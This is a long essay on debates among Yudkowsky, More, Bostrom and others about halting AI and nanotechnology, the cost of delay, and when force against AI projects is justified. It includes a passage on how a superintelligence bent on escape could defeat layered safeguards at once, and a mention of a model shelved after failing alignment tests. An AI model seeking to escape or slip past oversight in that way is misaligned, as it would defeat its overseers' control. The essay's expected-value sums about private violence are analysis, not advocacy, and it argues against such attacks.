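Yudkowsky wrote in the *Principles* that nanotechnology would "inevitably lead to a planetwide and very short war", and he had expected the war before 2015. It hasn't happened, and nobody has built the self-copying machines it would be fought with. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists nanotechnology as a possible case of restraint that it has not investigated, but technical difficulty seems a more likely reason that the machines don't exist. The chip company employee who told Yudkowsky in 1999 that hardware doesn't arrive overnight was right. Yudkowsky had wanted AI to be built before the war, so his main reason for hurrying was mistaken.

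He did better on timing for AI itself, which he expected around 2020, but he and nearly everyone else misjudged how people would build it. They pictured lone programmers, students in their rooms and small laboratories. Instead, a few companies train the most capable systems in enormous data centres and advertise the results. These companies keep many of their methods private, but they are easy to find.

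The hardware is even more concentrated than the companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that governments could monitor AI chips, largely because making advanced ones is so complex and centralised. In this respect AI is more like uranium than a computer virus, and it is easier to hold back than the people arguing in 2000 had reason to expect.

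Open-weight models make a dangerous technology harder to hold back. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run the model, and the developer cannot take it back. The best of these models are Chinese and only some months behind the leading American systems. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a congressional report that names Airbnb and DoorDash among the users of Chinese models and warns that removing the models later would take years. Controls on chips can limit who trains the next large model, but they do little about one already on thousands of computers. If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed system, governments may have less than a year before anyone can download a model that has it.

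Better algorithms could also make large clusters unnecessary. The draft treaty's commentary points out that people learn from far less data than today's AIs, which means that much more efficient methods probably exist. The draft would therefore restrict some research as well as chips, and its commentary says a ban must cover new ways of making chips that nobody can track. These are limits on knowledge, as Joy wanted, and they would be much harder to enforce than limits on data centres. Edwin Evans argued in 1999 that regulation would only get harder with time. He has been wrong about nanotechnology so far but may well be right about AI.

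### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop the technology he once tried to build before anyone else. In March 2023 he wrote in *Time* that he had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, because he thought its demands were too weak. He argued that the world should shut down all large training runs indefinitely. In September 2025 he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (called the Singularity Institute until 2013). Researchers there wrote the draft treaty, which appeared two months later.

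Mindplex reports that Yudkowsky considers Friendly AI a failed project. He had planned a mind whose goals its programmers would design and understand, and he thinks today's systems are so opaque that giving them the right goals is nearly impossible.

This undermines part of his old argument against bans. In 2000 he feared that a ban would hand the technology to worse people, which matters only if better people would have got a better result. If a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, as the word "anyone" in the book's title implies, driving careful researchers out of the field would not make the outcome worse.

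His pessimism also lowers the chance of success that a ban needs to be worth attempting. With his 2001 figures, a 20 per cent risk of extinction without a ban and 90 per cent after a failed one, a ban needs about a 78 per cent chance. If the risk without a ban is instead 95 per cent and a failed ban makes extinction certain, any chance above 5 per cent is enough, because failure adds only 5 percentage points to the risk.

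Someone can therefore accept everything in the historical record and still reject a halt. Yudkowsky's argument of 2000 still has force if a careful company has a good chance of building a safe superintelligence and a reckless one does not. He no longer believes that anyone is careful enough, but he has not really refuted the argument.

He had also objected in 2001 that there was no united "we" to give anything up. The concentration of chips partly answers this, because a treaty could begin with a few governments instead of the whole species. But those governments would include the United States and China, which are competing over AI, and they would have to enforce the treaty against countries that refused it.

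### The debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky argued online for his new position against More, Vita-More and Sandberg. He and More had agreed about bans in 2000, and More's view had hardly changed since. According to Mindplex, More stressed the danger of not using AI, arguing that everyone alive is dying of old age.

Yudkowsky's opponents defended what safety engineers call the Swiss cheese model, in which several imperfect safeguards each catch some of what the others miss. If each of four safeguards misses one failure in ten, and they fail independently, only one failure in 10,000 gets past all four. Airlines have become very safe this way. But safeguards against a superintelligence may not fail independently. A superintelligence that wanted to get out would look for a route through all four at once, and one misunderstanding about how it thinks could defeat every safeguard.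 The model is therefore a good reason for confidence about accidents with today's systems, but a much weaker one about an adversary cleverer than the people who designed the safeguards.

They also discussed "Moore's Law of Mad Science", a quip that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. It supports caution, but it also counts against a permanent ban, which would have to stop more people every year. The alternative they discussed was a "technological immune system" of defences such as vaccines, which is very close to what More had recommended when arguing against Joy. This makes sense for engineered disease, but Mindplex's example for AI, "lawyer bots", would be little use against the kind of AI that Yudkowsky fears.

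Other participants hoped that today's opaque models would help build transparent AI. If somebody managed that, Yudkowsky's main reason for giving up on Friendly AI would disappear, but even Mindplex's pro-AI author has doubts about it. Vita-More said that the four of them had known each other for decades and still weren't aligned. People can live with such disagreement, though it helps that none of the four could wipe out the others.

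### Restraint in 2026

Companies have held back individual models. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). Keeping a finished product off the market while competing for customers shows more restraint than More's argument would predict. But OpenAI had already built the model, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed a product by weeks and did not stop the technology.

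Anthropic moved the other way in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the statement's organisers cited this decision against the company. Max More would have approved of the decision, since he equated giving up a technology alone with disarming alone. The case shows how a promise to stop weakens when competitors have not made the same promise. A company selling shares to the public also has less freedom to keep such a promise than the biologists of 1974 had.

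An agreement among governments would address that problem. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it leads the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which Yudkowsky was trying to bring about in 2000. The topics he listed do not include a halt, but independent checks would be a start, because the biological weapons treaty had none.

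## What delay costs and what haste risks

A ban that works also holds back whatever good the technology would have done. For Yudkowsky, that good was an end to death. In the *Principles* he wrote that 150,000 people die every day, and that delaying the Singularity would condemn many people then living to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay alive. In January 2001 he told the Extropians that stopping those deaths had been one of his main moral motives since he first heard the word "Singularity".

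More used the same argument against Joy. He wrote that he too worried about human extinction, but saw it happening every day, one person at a time, through ageing and death, which he called a "serial extinction of humanity". He expected later generations to wonder why crowds had protested against genetically modified crops but never demonstrated for research on ageing. Bradbury's remark about the blood of billions also relies on this argument.

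More's phrase obscures the difference between individual deaths and extinction. When people die one by one, others are born and carry on, but after an extinction nobody is left to carry on. People who disagree about delay often disagree about how much that difference matters.

### What the argument assumes

Nobody could have saved the 150,000 people who died on the day Yudkowsky wrote, because the technology did not exist. The lives lost to a day's delay are those of people who die just before the technology arrives, so the argument applies to people now living only if it arrives within their lifetimes. The argument also depends on a day lost in research postponing the arrival by a day, which is far from certain if a ban stops one laboratory and others continue.

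Yudkowsky was sure that the technology would come soon. By January 2001 he had moved his expected date for the Singularity from 2025 to 2008. That July he told the list that anyone under forty "essentially" had a "cast-iron guarantee" of not dying of old age, though goo or a truck might still kill them. He thought a serious setback might delay the Singularity until 2020, and that everything would be over before 2030, one way or the other. A list member who signed as Reason thought this sounded like faith in technology and asked for arguments based on numbers. Yudkowsky replied that with enough slack in the numbers a person could prove anything, which is true but is also a reason not to offer guarantees.

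He still has until 2030, but about 1.4 billion people have died since he wrote. More has also become cautious, and Turing Church reports that he doubts today's AI designs will solve ageing in the immediate future. If he is right, pausing work on them would cause fewer deaths than the argument implies, though the designs would presumably also be less dangerous.

The technology must also reach everyone. In March 1999 Yudkowsky told den Otter that the chance of some people transcending while others died was "effectively zero", because no one who kept their own self would kill their fellow humans. In the *Principles* he gave a different reason, that the forces involved would be too large for differences between people to matter, like a tidal wave crossing a pond. His conclusion is plausible if a single superintelligence remakes the world at once, but much less so if AI produces a series of expensive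 treatments, since rich people usually get new medicines first.

### The break-even sum

Around 2000, about 150,000 people died each day, or 55 million a year, which was 0.9 per cent of the world's 6.1 billion people. Suppose that success would save everyone then alive and that failure would kill them all. If success is nearly certain, a year's delay saves lives on balance when it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.9 percentage points.

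The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. It counts only people already alive and treats all their deaths as equally bad.

| Assumptions | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| 99 per cent chance of success | 0.9 points |
| 50 per cent chance of success | 0.45 points |
| 30 per cent chance of success | 0.27 points |
| 30 per cent chance, and half of those who die during the delay would have died anyway | 0.14 points |
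| 30 per cent chance, and a 5 per cent chance that a nanotechnology war kills everyone during the year | 1.9 points |

Waiting is easier to justify when success is less likely, because a person who dies during the delay loses only a chance of being saved. Yudkowsky put humanity's chances at 30 per cent at most. At 30 per cent, a year's delay is worth it if it reduces the danger by about one part in 260. A year of safety work might well achieve that, unless the delay also lets worse people get the technology, as he feared.

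The last row is closer to his real reason for hurrying. In March 1999, in a message that den Otter quoted, he said the altruistic argument supplemented a "very practical" one, that without superhuman intelligence "*real soon*, we're dead meat". The 5 per cent figure is invented, but it shows how the fear of war could matter much more than the deaths from old age. His pessimism about AI would have been a reason to wait if he had not feared war.

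### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, saw a far larger loss from delay than Yudkowsky did. He argued that with very advanced technology, an enormous number of people could live happily in the part of the universe that humanity can reach, and that every year of delay loses some of those lives. He still concluded that utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, should maximize the safety of technological development rather than its speed.

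Suppose that a successful civilisation would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. A one-year delay would then lose a billionth of its value, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth, as much as a ten-million-year delay would lose. If success is nearly certain, the cut in risk needed to offset a one-year delay falls from 0.9 percentage points to a ten-millionth of a point. Deaths during the delay still count, but they are a tiny part of the total.

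Many people reject this way of counting. On a "person-affecting" view, an action should be judged by how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway. Someone who never exists cannot be harmed, so leaving the galaxy empty wrongs nobody. This view keeps the break-even figure near 0.9 points. But suppose everyone now alive chose to have no children, and nobody suffered as a result. Someone who holds this view would find it hard to say what was wrong with humanity ending that way.

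Another objection is that numbers this large are dangerous to act on. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls a later claim by Bostrom that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. That implies a future of at least ten million billion people. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking this literally. His unease was justified, because almost any sacrifice looks small beside such a future and nobody can measure so small a change in risk.

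### A Singularity that kills everyone

Someone who judges outcomes by the number of happy lives must also decide whether those lives have to be human. If machines could live happy lives equally well, then by that count a superintelligence that killed humanity and filled the galaxy with happy machines would waste very little.

Yudkowsky came close to accepting this. He hoped for what he called Apotheosis, endless growth for every human being. But he wrote in the *Principles* that even if people somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate them, this "Shiva-Singularity" might still be a goal for all humanity to share. Dying while creating something better seemed to him "significantly less pointless" than dying of old age or in a nanotechnology war. He called this possibility much less attractive than Apotheosis, but he urged readers to think openly about the chance that people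 are barred from any better world, because doing so would make it less frightening.

The passage undermines the argument just before it. If a superintelligence would kill everyone, each year of delay would give everyone alive, including his grandparents, another year. He could answer that some generation has to face the choice, as Yudkowsky had told den Otter in September 1998: "Why push it off, even if we could?" But putting off certain death would let people live and raise children in the meantime.

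He also assumed that whatever replaced humanity would be better. In the *Principles* he trusted that an intelligence could have a conscience and would not be "blindly destructive". But by January 2001 he had concluded that making a superintelligence friendly might take additional effort. If kindness doesn't come automatically with intelligence, neither does any other quality that would justify humanity dying to make way for a superintelligence.

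Den Otter thought such remarks would frighten the public. In January 2000 he wrote that without hard data people must assume a 50 per cent chance of extinction from AI, and Yudkowsky answered, "That's good enough for me!" In March den Otter parodied Yudkowsky's view as being that AIs may wipe people out, but that this is fine if they find the meaning of life. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that people would have to face the danger sooner or later, and that facing it sooner left less time for something else to kill them.

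The matter came up again in January 2001, when Jim Fehlinger told the list that, as he remembered it, Yudkowsky thought humanity's fate did not matter once it had produced a superintelligence. Fehlinger had seen Kurzweil show a graph of economic growth on which the Great Depression was a small dip. He thought human extinction might hardly show on a similar graph drawn by posthumans, and that most people would consider anyone who could contemplate this calmly a bit of a monster.

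Yudkowsky replied that he saw no conflict of interest between humanity and the Singularity, and that he now expected individuals to be able to opt out. Fehlinger apologised in case he had missed a change of position, and explained that he had been paraphrasing from memory. Fehlinger's paraphrase was too strong, but it had some basis. The *Principles* still included the Shiva-Singularity after Yudkowsky revised them three months later.

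Finney defended replacement more directly. He asked why people should be horrified at dying and leaving the world to their machines when they accept dying and leaving it to their children, and he thought it mattered little whether descendants were "meat or metal". This is a reasonable answer to someone who dislikes machines as such, but the comparison with children leaves out the extermination of humanity, which is what most people would object to. The novelist Charlie Stross objected on this point, saying he would be "somewhat surprised and offended" by any version of the Singularity that required humanity to get out of the way, as opposed to one that politely offered to coexist.

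### Whether technology has made people safer

The deaths-per-day argument relies on technology's record of solving human problems. Philippe Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, disputes that record but still supports transhumanism.

Verdoux argues that transhumanists count the problems technology solves and overlook the ones it creates. Kurzweil, for example, proposed defensive "blue goo" nanomachines to fight grey goo. If they worked, people would be about as safe as they were before anyone invented grey goo, but would have an expensive defence system to maintain. Verdoux also accuses Kurzweil of picking an easy comparison in the Europe of a few centuries ago, where life was short and full of disease. Anthropologists such as Mark Cohen have found that health declined when people took up farming and did not clearly recover until the twentieth century, and then mainly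 in rich countries.

This usefully corrects the idea that technology steadily improves life. It weakens the argument about delay less, because a cure helps a sick person whether or not civilisation caused the disease. Technology also did not create ageing, which More most wanted to cure, since hunter-gatherers aged and died too.

Verdoux's other argument is about extinction. Bostrom had listed 23 categories of risk to humanity's survival or potential, against one or two before 1945, so Verdoux calculates that the number will have risen 12- to 23-fold in a century. The count is a weak measure, because anyone can divide a danger into more categories, and four of Bostrom's are for "something unforeseen". Verdoux also sees a rising trend in published estimates, from Leslie's 30 per cent over five centuries to Bostrom's at least 25 per cent and the astronomer Martin Rees's 50 per cent, both over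 about a century. But these are different people's guesses about overlapping periods, so they cannot show that the danger has grown. The simpler point, that before 1945 people had no weapon that might have ended civilisation, is much more convincing.

Even so, Verdoux thinks people should develop the technologies. Like Yudkowsky and Kurzweil, he expects bans to drive research underground, and he hopes that people with enhanced minds would manage the risks better. He calls his position "rational capitulationism" and argues, in effect, that transhumanism is the safest of several unsafe routes. Someone can therefore accept that technology is increasing the danger and still oppose delay, but only if bans do drive research underground. The record of bans is much more mixed than he allows.

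### Bostrom's return to the living

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), published twenty-three years after *Astronomical Waste*, returns to the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people now die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) drew attention to the paper that February.

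He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching then increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, so it does so for any x below about 97 per cent. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

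In practice people can also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's basic model, people should launch when another year's improvement in safety would no longer make up for another year's deaths. From his equations, that happens when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate after a success, and r is the rate at which the risk declines. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 per cent (one in 40) and m₁ at 0.07 per cent (one in 1,400). If the risk shrinks by a tenth each year, r is about 10.5 per cent, and people should launch once the risk is down to 19 per cent. Starting from a risk of 20 per cent they would wait about eight months, and from 50 per cent about nine years.

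The result depends heavily on the assumed death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. That rate gives the right average lifespan but spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. The actual rate is about 0.75 per cent a year (62 million deaths among some 8.3 billion people). At that rate, people should launch when the risk is about 6 per cent, and the wait from a 20 per cent risk grows from eight months to about eleven years. The true wait is somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now living will rise as they age, but the basic model clearly overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

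Bostrom adds that people should wait longer if they care less about the distant future, or if the thousandth year of life is worth less to them than the fiftieth. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, they should usually launch superintelligence sooner.

Bostrom's most useful refinement is to separate building the system from releasing it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it and use it to help them. He therefore thinks a pause of months or a few years at that point would improve safety more than an equally long pause earlier. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on developers being able to contain the finished system while they study it, and to pause despite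 competition. Bostrom himself says the leading developer is only a small number of months ahead.

He also identifies a way to reduce the deaths that waiting would cause. If medicine without superintelligence could cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year delay would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year delay does now. Someone who shares More's horror of ageing and Yudkowsky's present fear of AI could therefore fund research on ageing and ask AI developers to wait.

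Bostrom says that his analysis does not support any particular policy. Replying to critics of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view. Häggström still thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish the person-affecting half of the analysis first, when a mistaken launch might prevent the other half from ever appearing. He especially fears its effect on the heads of AI companies.

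Häggström also doubts that the sums describe what people want. He suggests that the average person would not accept a 95 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030, or 20 per cent, or even 1 per cent, for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, but he is 58, and on Bostrom's reasoning older people have more reason than the young to favour an early launch. Many people also care what happens to humanity after they die, which is left out when only their own years of life are counted.

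His last complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds a superintelligence. He would not require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. A worldwide vote would be very hard to organise, but it would test Bostrom's claim that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner.

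## When, if ever, risk justifies force

Someone who fears a technology can argue against it, protest, or refuse to work on it. A government can ban it and enforce the ban with police or, as a last resort, soldiers. A person can also decide alone that the danger justifies planting a bomb. Most people see large moral differences between non-violent pressure, force by a state under law or treaty, and private force.

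The Extropians often did not distinguish between legal regulation and violence. Yudkowsky's principle of Nonsuppression ruled out all coercion, so a Nanotechnology Safety Act would violate it, as would murdering a nanotechnologist. In a single message in 2000, Leitl went from safety regulations to nuclear weapons without saying who would be entitled to use the weapons. Finney thought that Joy's premises could justify a bombing campaign, although Joy had asked for inspections and a code of conduct.

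Libertarianism explains much of this. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* opens with a line from the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that Yudkowsky read as a child. O'Rourke argued that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head, because a person who refuses to pay the tax and the fine, then tries to escape from jail, will be shot. Yudkowsky concluded that government is violence, though sometimes rightful violence.

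Regulation is in a sense a kind of violence, but that idea is a poor guide to dealing with dangerous technologies. It leaves someone who becomes convinced that regulation is necessary with no clear line between himself and a bomber. Yudkowsky now draws that line by arguing that the law, at its best, is force that people can predict and avoid. It comes from a few known sources whose rules anyone can learn, and a person who obeys them is safe. No researcher can learn the rules of every stranger who might attack him. The essay *Terrorism is bad actually* adds that when only the state may use violence, even the weakest person can take a large company to court.

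A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that force by a state is not the same as force that follows rules. The reader argued that Parliament fought Charles I because he was breaking accepted norms, and that many governments use violence capriciously. The correction is fair. A good law, unlike a bomb, gives people a chance to comply and lets someone else correct a mistake. A secret police force may do neither, but a lone attacker also does neither, so the correction doesn't justify his violence.

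### Bostrom's last resort

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) considered when a government might rightly use force to stop another country's research. His answer resembles a much more careful version of Yudkowsky's 1999 plan for Zyvex to conquer the world. Bostrom had discussed the paper with Joy and received comments from Hanson and Brian Atkins.

He imagined that a leading laboratory had just built a general assembler. Experts could already tell that destructive self-copying machines would be much easier to make than a defence against them. Designs for such machines might be on the internet, and most of the research behind the assembler was public, so other laboratories would soon catch up. Hate groups and eventually "lone psychopaths" would then get the technology, and sooner or later one of them would destroy the living world.

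In that situation, Bostrom argued, responsible countries should agree to limit the uses of assemblers, without necessarily banning them, until they had reliable defences, and should monitor each other. They should first pressure any country that refused to join. If persuasion failed, they would have to use force or threaten it, even before the other country had attacked anyone. He called this "a responsibility that must not be abrogated". But the force should be no greater than necessary, and it might be right to compensate the country's people, many of whom would bear little or no blame for their leaders' decision.

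Bostrom's example concerns the spread of an existing technology, not AI. Yudkowsky had also been willing to suppress such spread. In the same paper, Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because it could help people survive nanotechnology. He also did not give individuals permission to use force. A lone bomber cannot offer a country a treaty or inspect its laboratories, as was supposed to happen before force was used, or compensate its people, as might happen afterward.

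The argument is persuasive for the case he described, because he assumed certainty in describing it. Real governments have to rely on intelligence reports, which can be wrong. In March 2003, about a year after the paper appeared, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. Both governments made this mistake despite having courts, legislatures and large intelligence services.

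Bostrom also wrote that a country's mere decision to develop such a technology without enough regulation "must be interpreted as an act of aggression", since it would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles at random. This is the most dangerous claim in his argument, because a government could apply it to almost any rival's research. He wanted people to discuss it early because democracies find it hard to act before they have seen a disaster, and the first disaster might leave no chance to act afterwards. That is a good reason for early discussion, but it also means that nobody could check the forecast before using force.

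### Corrupted hardware

In 1999 Yudkowsky told den Otter that assassination would backfire. Soon afterwards he wrote in the *Principles* that people should distrust themselves because the end they seek so often fails to come about. Yudkowsky (2008) gave a more specific reason in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, arguing that humans run on "corrupted hardware".

Yudkowsky argued that evolution may have given people sincere beliefs that serve selfish purposes. A revolutionary sincerely believes that he is better than the current rulers and would use power for the good of the tribe. Once he has power, it corrupts him too, because ancestors who behaved this way left more descendants. If this is right, a strong feeling that seizing power would help everyone is weak evidence that it would, because the revolutionary would have that feeling either way. Yudkowsky therefore proposed rules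 that sound like nonsense at first, such as "do not murder even for the good of the tribe". He still judged actions by their consequences, but he thought letting humans make exceptions had terrible consequences.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in 100,000 could prevent a catastrophe by killing somebody, and knows it, while one in 1,000 wrongly believes the same thing. Among 100,000 people, one is right and about 100 are wrong, and all of them feel equally sure. Anyone who is convinced should therefore put his chance of being right at about 1 per cent.

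A 1 per cent chance of saving eight billion people from extinction is worth 80 million lives in expectation, so low odds of being right don't rule out force by themselves. The case against force also depends on mistaken attacks doing harm. If only one attack in a hundred is correct, and each mistaken one raises the risk of extinction by a hundredth as much as the correct one lowers it, the good and the harm roughly cancel out. Attacks on laboratories can easily do that much harm, for example by driving the surviving projects into secrecy.

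In a companion essay, Yudkowsky called such rules "ethical injunctions" and gave a second reason for them, that some kinds of action occasionally go disastrously wrong in ways the planner never considered. He expected clever readers to propose allowing for both problems and redoing the calculation, but they would be redoing it with the same brain. He had also noticed that people who think they are cleverer than their ethics always argue for less strictness, which is a good sign that something other than reasoning is at work.

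The 2008 essays make an important correction to his earlier views, since their rule against seizing power for the good of the tribe plainly forbids Zyvex from conquering the world. But he was still planning to build a Friendly AI, and he exempted it from the rule. He wrote that a well-designed AI might rightly push one man in front of a train to save five people, because it would have no evolved tendency to be corrupted by power. But people who do have that tendency would have to build the AI, and he had still not explained why they should distrust themselves less than anyone else should.

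### Whether the rule forbids too much

One objection is that some killings in a good cause seem justified. Yudkowsky himself raised the hard case of the ferry *Hydro*, which Norwegian saboteurs sank in 1944 because it was carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. Eighteen people died. A watchman had found the saboteurs on board and let them stay because they said they were hiding from the Gestapo, and they did not warn him. Yudkowsky thought Germany very likely wouldn't have got the bomb anyway, but he could not "say a word against it".

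The saboteurs had approval from London and were fighting an occupying army, so the case is closer to state force than to private force. The attempt by German officers to kill Hitler in July 1944 is a better test of private force. No government backed the officers, and most people admire them. But they had no court or election to turn to. Hitler was also already murdering millions of people, so they did not have to rely on a disputed forecast.

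Yudkowsky wrote that he could not endorse a rule that binds in every possible situation, so he can accept such exceptions. Someone who attacks an AI company in a democracy is in a very different position from the German officers, because he can still campaign for a law and because well-informed people disagree about whether the disaster he fears will happen. The case is harder if he thinks the law will come too late. Yudkowsky was close to that view in 2023, when he said he did not expect governments to adopt his plan and expected everyone to die. Someone that pessimistic needs another reason not to use violence, and Yudkowsky's is that it would not work.

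### Striking a data centre under a treaty

Yudkowsky set out that plan in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *Time* in March 2023. He called on governments to close all the large clusters of chips used to train AI and to limit how much computing power anyone may use for training. They would lower the limit as algorithms improved, make no exceptions for their own militaries, and track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

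Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten such countries with nuclear weapons. He replied that he meant conventional weapons, and that he supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. But he wanted governments to go ahead even if the other country had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. In 2026 he gave the example of North Korea, which has about 50 bombs. He thought it would probably not use them, because it would know how that would end. So Vice was wrong about who would use nuclear weapons first, but Yudkowsky does accept some risk of nuclear war.

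Whether that risk is worth taking depends on the odds. If a strike had a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that killed a billion people, it would kill 50 million people on average. It would therefore save lives on balance only if the data centre had more than about a 0.6 per cent chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive. Yudkowsky thinks the chance is far higher, but someone who put it at 0.1 per cent should consider the strike a terrible crime.

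Leitl faced the same difficulty in 2000, since he also had to act on odds that others disputed. A treaty does not remove the difficulty, but it improves on Leitl's plan to get second, third and fourth opinions. Governments with rival interests and their own experts would have to agree about the danger, so the person who wanted to attack could not choose only advisers who shared his view. The other country would also know the rule beforehand and could avoid the strike by obeying it.

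Yudkowsky insists on describing the force plainly because, he argues, many wars have started when one side did not believe the other would fight. On one view, for example, Hitler invaded Poland partly because he took the polite language of British warnings as a sign of weakness. The argument is sound if the countries making the threat would carry it out, but if they wouldn't, plain language only makes their bluff easier to call.

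A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* objected that no treaty he knew of allows its members to attack a non-member that has attacked nobody. Yudkowsky had cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. The commenter thought Israel was right to bomb it, but pointed out that the raid was unlawful and so could hardly serve as a precedent for lawful force. The United Nations Security Council had condemned the raid.

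This is a serious problem for someone whose argument relies so heavily on the word "lawful". The best solution would be for the Security Council to authorise a strike, as it can when it finds a threat to international peace. The United States and China could each veto this, but Yudkowsky's plan already needs the support of both. Russia, Britain and France could each block it too. Without the Council's authorisation, the strike would still be predictable and avoidable, but not lawful in the ordinary sense.

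The success of the Osirak raid is also disputed. Yudkowsky argued that without it Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Some historians think the raid instead persuaded Saddam Hussein to start a larger secret programme. If they are right, state force can push a technology into secrecy, as Yudkowsky once expected bans to do, though a large AI data centre would be harder to hide than a laboratory.

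Another reader rejected the distinction. He would not bomb a data centre even if his government told him it was legal, so he would not ask the government to do it for him. Few people reason this way about the police, whom they expect to break down doors they would never break down themselves. But the reader was right that a person who votes for an airstrike bears some responsibility for it. Yudkowsky agrees, and says he wrote openly about force so that critics could weigh its harm honestly.

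### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In October 2006 Goertzel asked on an AI mailing list whether Hugo de Garis's forecast of a violent conflict over the Singularity was really implausible. One member found it absurd, writing that nobody had ever seen ten geeks march in formation and that a war between lovers of chocolate and strawberry ice cream was more likely. Someone replied that the Luddites had drilled at night on the moors and fought battles with soldiers. The sceptic has been right about armies so far, but one person can carry out an attack alone.

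On 10 April 2026 somebody attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, with a firebomb. Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported that the accused was a man from Texas and that police were trying to identify a young woman who might have helped him. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) covered a hearing on 8 July, at which a judge set the date of his preliminary hearing and details emerged about his mental health. No court had yet decided whether he did it or why.

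Yudkowsky responded to the attack in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He wrote that the leaders of the movement against superintelligence were all begging their supporters not to be violent, as they had before, but more loudly. Some advocates of faster AI development were taunting those supporters for not using violence if they believed what they said. He noted that others on the same side had objected, and he blamed the taunts on "bad apples and not a bad barrel". He told young people tempted to respond that their opponents would not be goading them into violence if those opponents thought it would help the movement.

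Other critics said that any criticism of AI was "stochastic terrorism", meaning that some unknown listener would sooner or later react to it with violence. Yudkowsky answered that a movement's leaders should ask their supporters to behave, and that he and others had done so. He did not think leaders could be expected to persuade every mentally ill person, or that society should let such a person's possible reaction decide what others may say.

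The critics have a stronger point than this exchange suggests. Someone who says that a company is about to kill everybody's children gives his listeners a motive for violence, whatever he adds about treaties. At least one reader drew the conclusion the critics feared. In 2023 a commenter discussing Yudkowsky's *Time* article wrote that violence might be rational for a person who expected a sudden leap to superintelligence and probable doom.

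But every sincere warning of mass death carries this risk, and the risk doesn't show that a warning is false. Yudkowsky drew a comparison with the many people after 1945 who expected a nuclear war to kill their families, yet did not attack the owners of uranium mines. They knew that attacks wouldn't help, and worked instead for agreements to stop the weapons from spreading. It is fair to ask people who give such warnings to explain why violence would fail, and to do so as clearly as they explain the danger.

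### Why private violence would fail

Yudkowsky argues that an attack might change who builds the first superintelligence but would not stop it from being built. Several companies are pursuing the same goal, and each would replace a leader who lost heart. If one company collapsed, its competitors would buy its chips. No single researcher holds an essential secret, so if one died, another would make a different discovery a few months later. A ban in only one country would also fail, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people everywhere.

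Yudkowsky compared private violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which does not work however desperate the parent is. A reader objected that an attacker would not recognise himself in this comparison, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas the head of an AI company has some influence on AI. The reader was right, since Yudkowsky himself allows that shutting down part of the research would slightly delay human extinction, and the extra time alive would be worth something.

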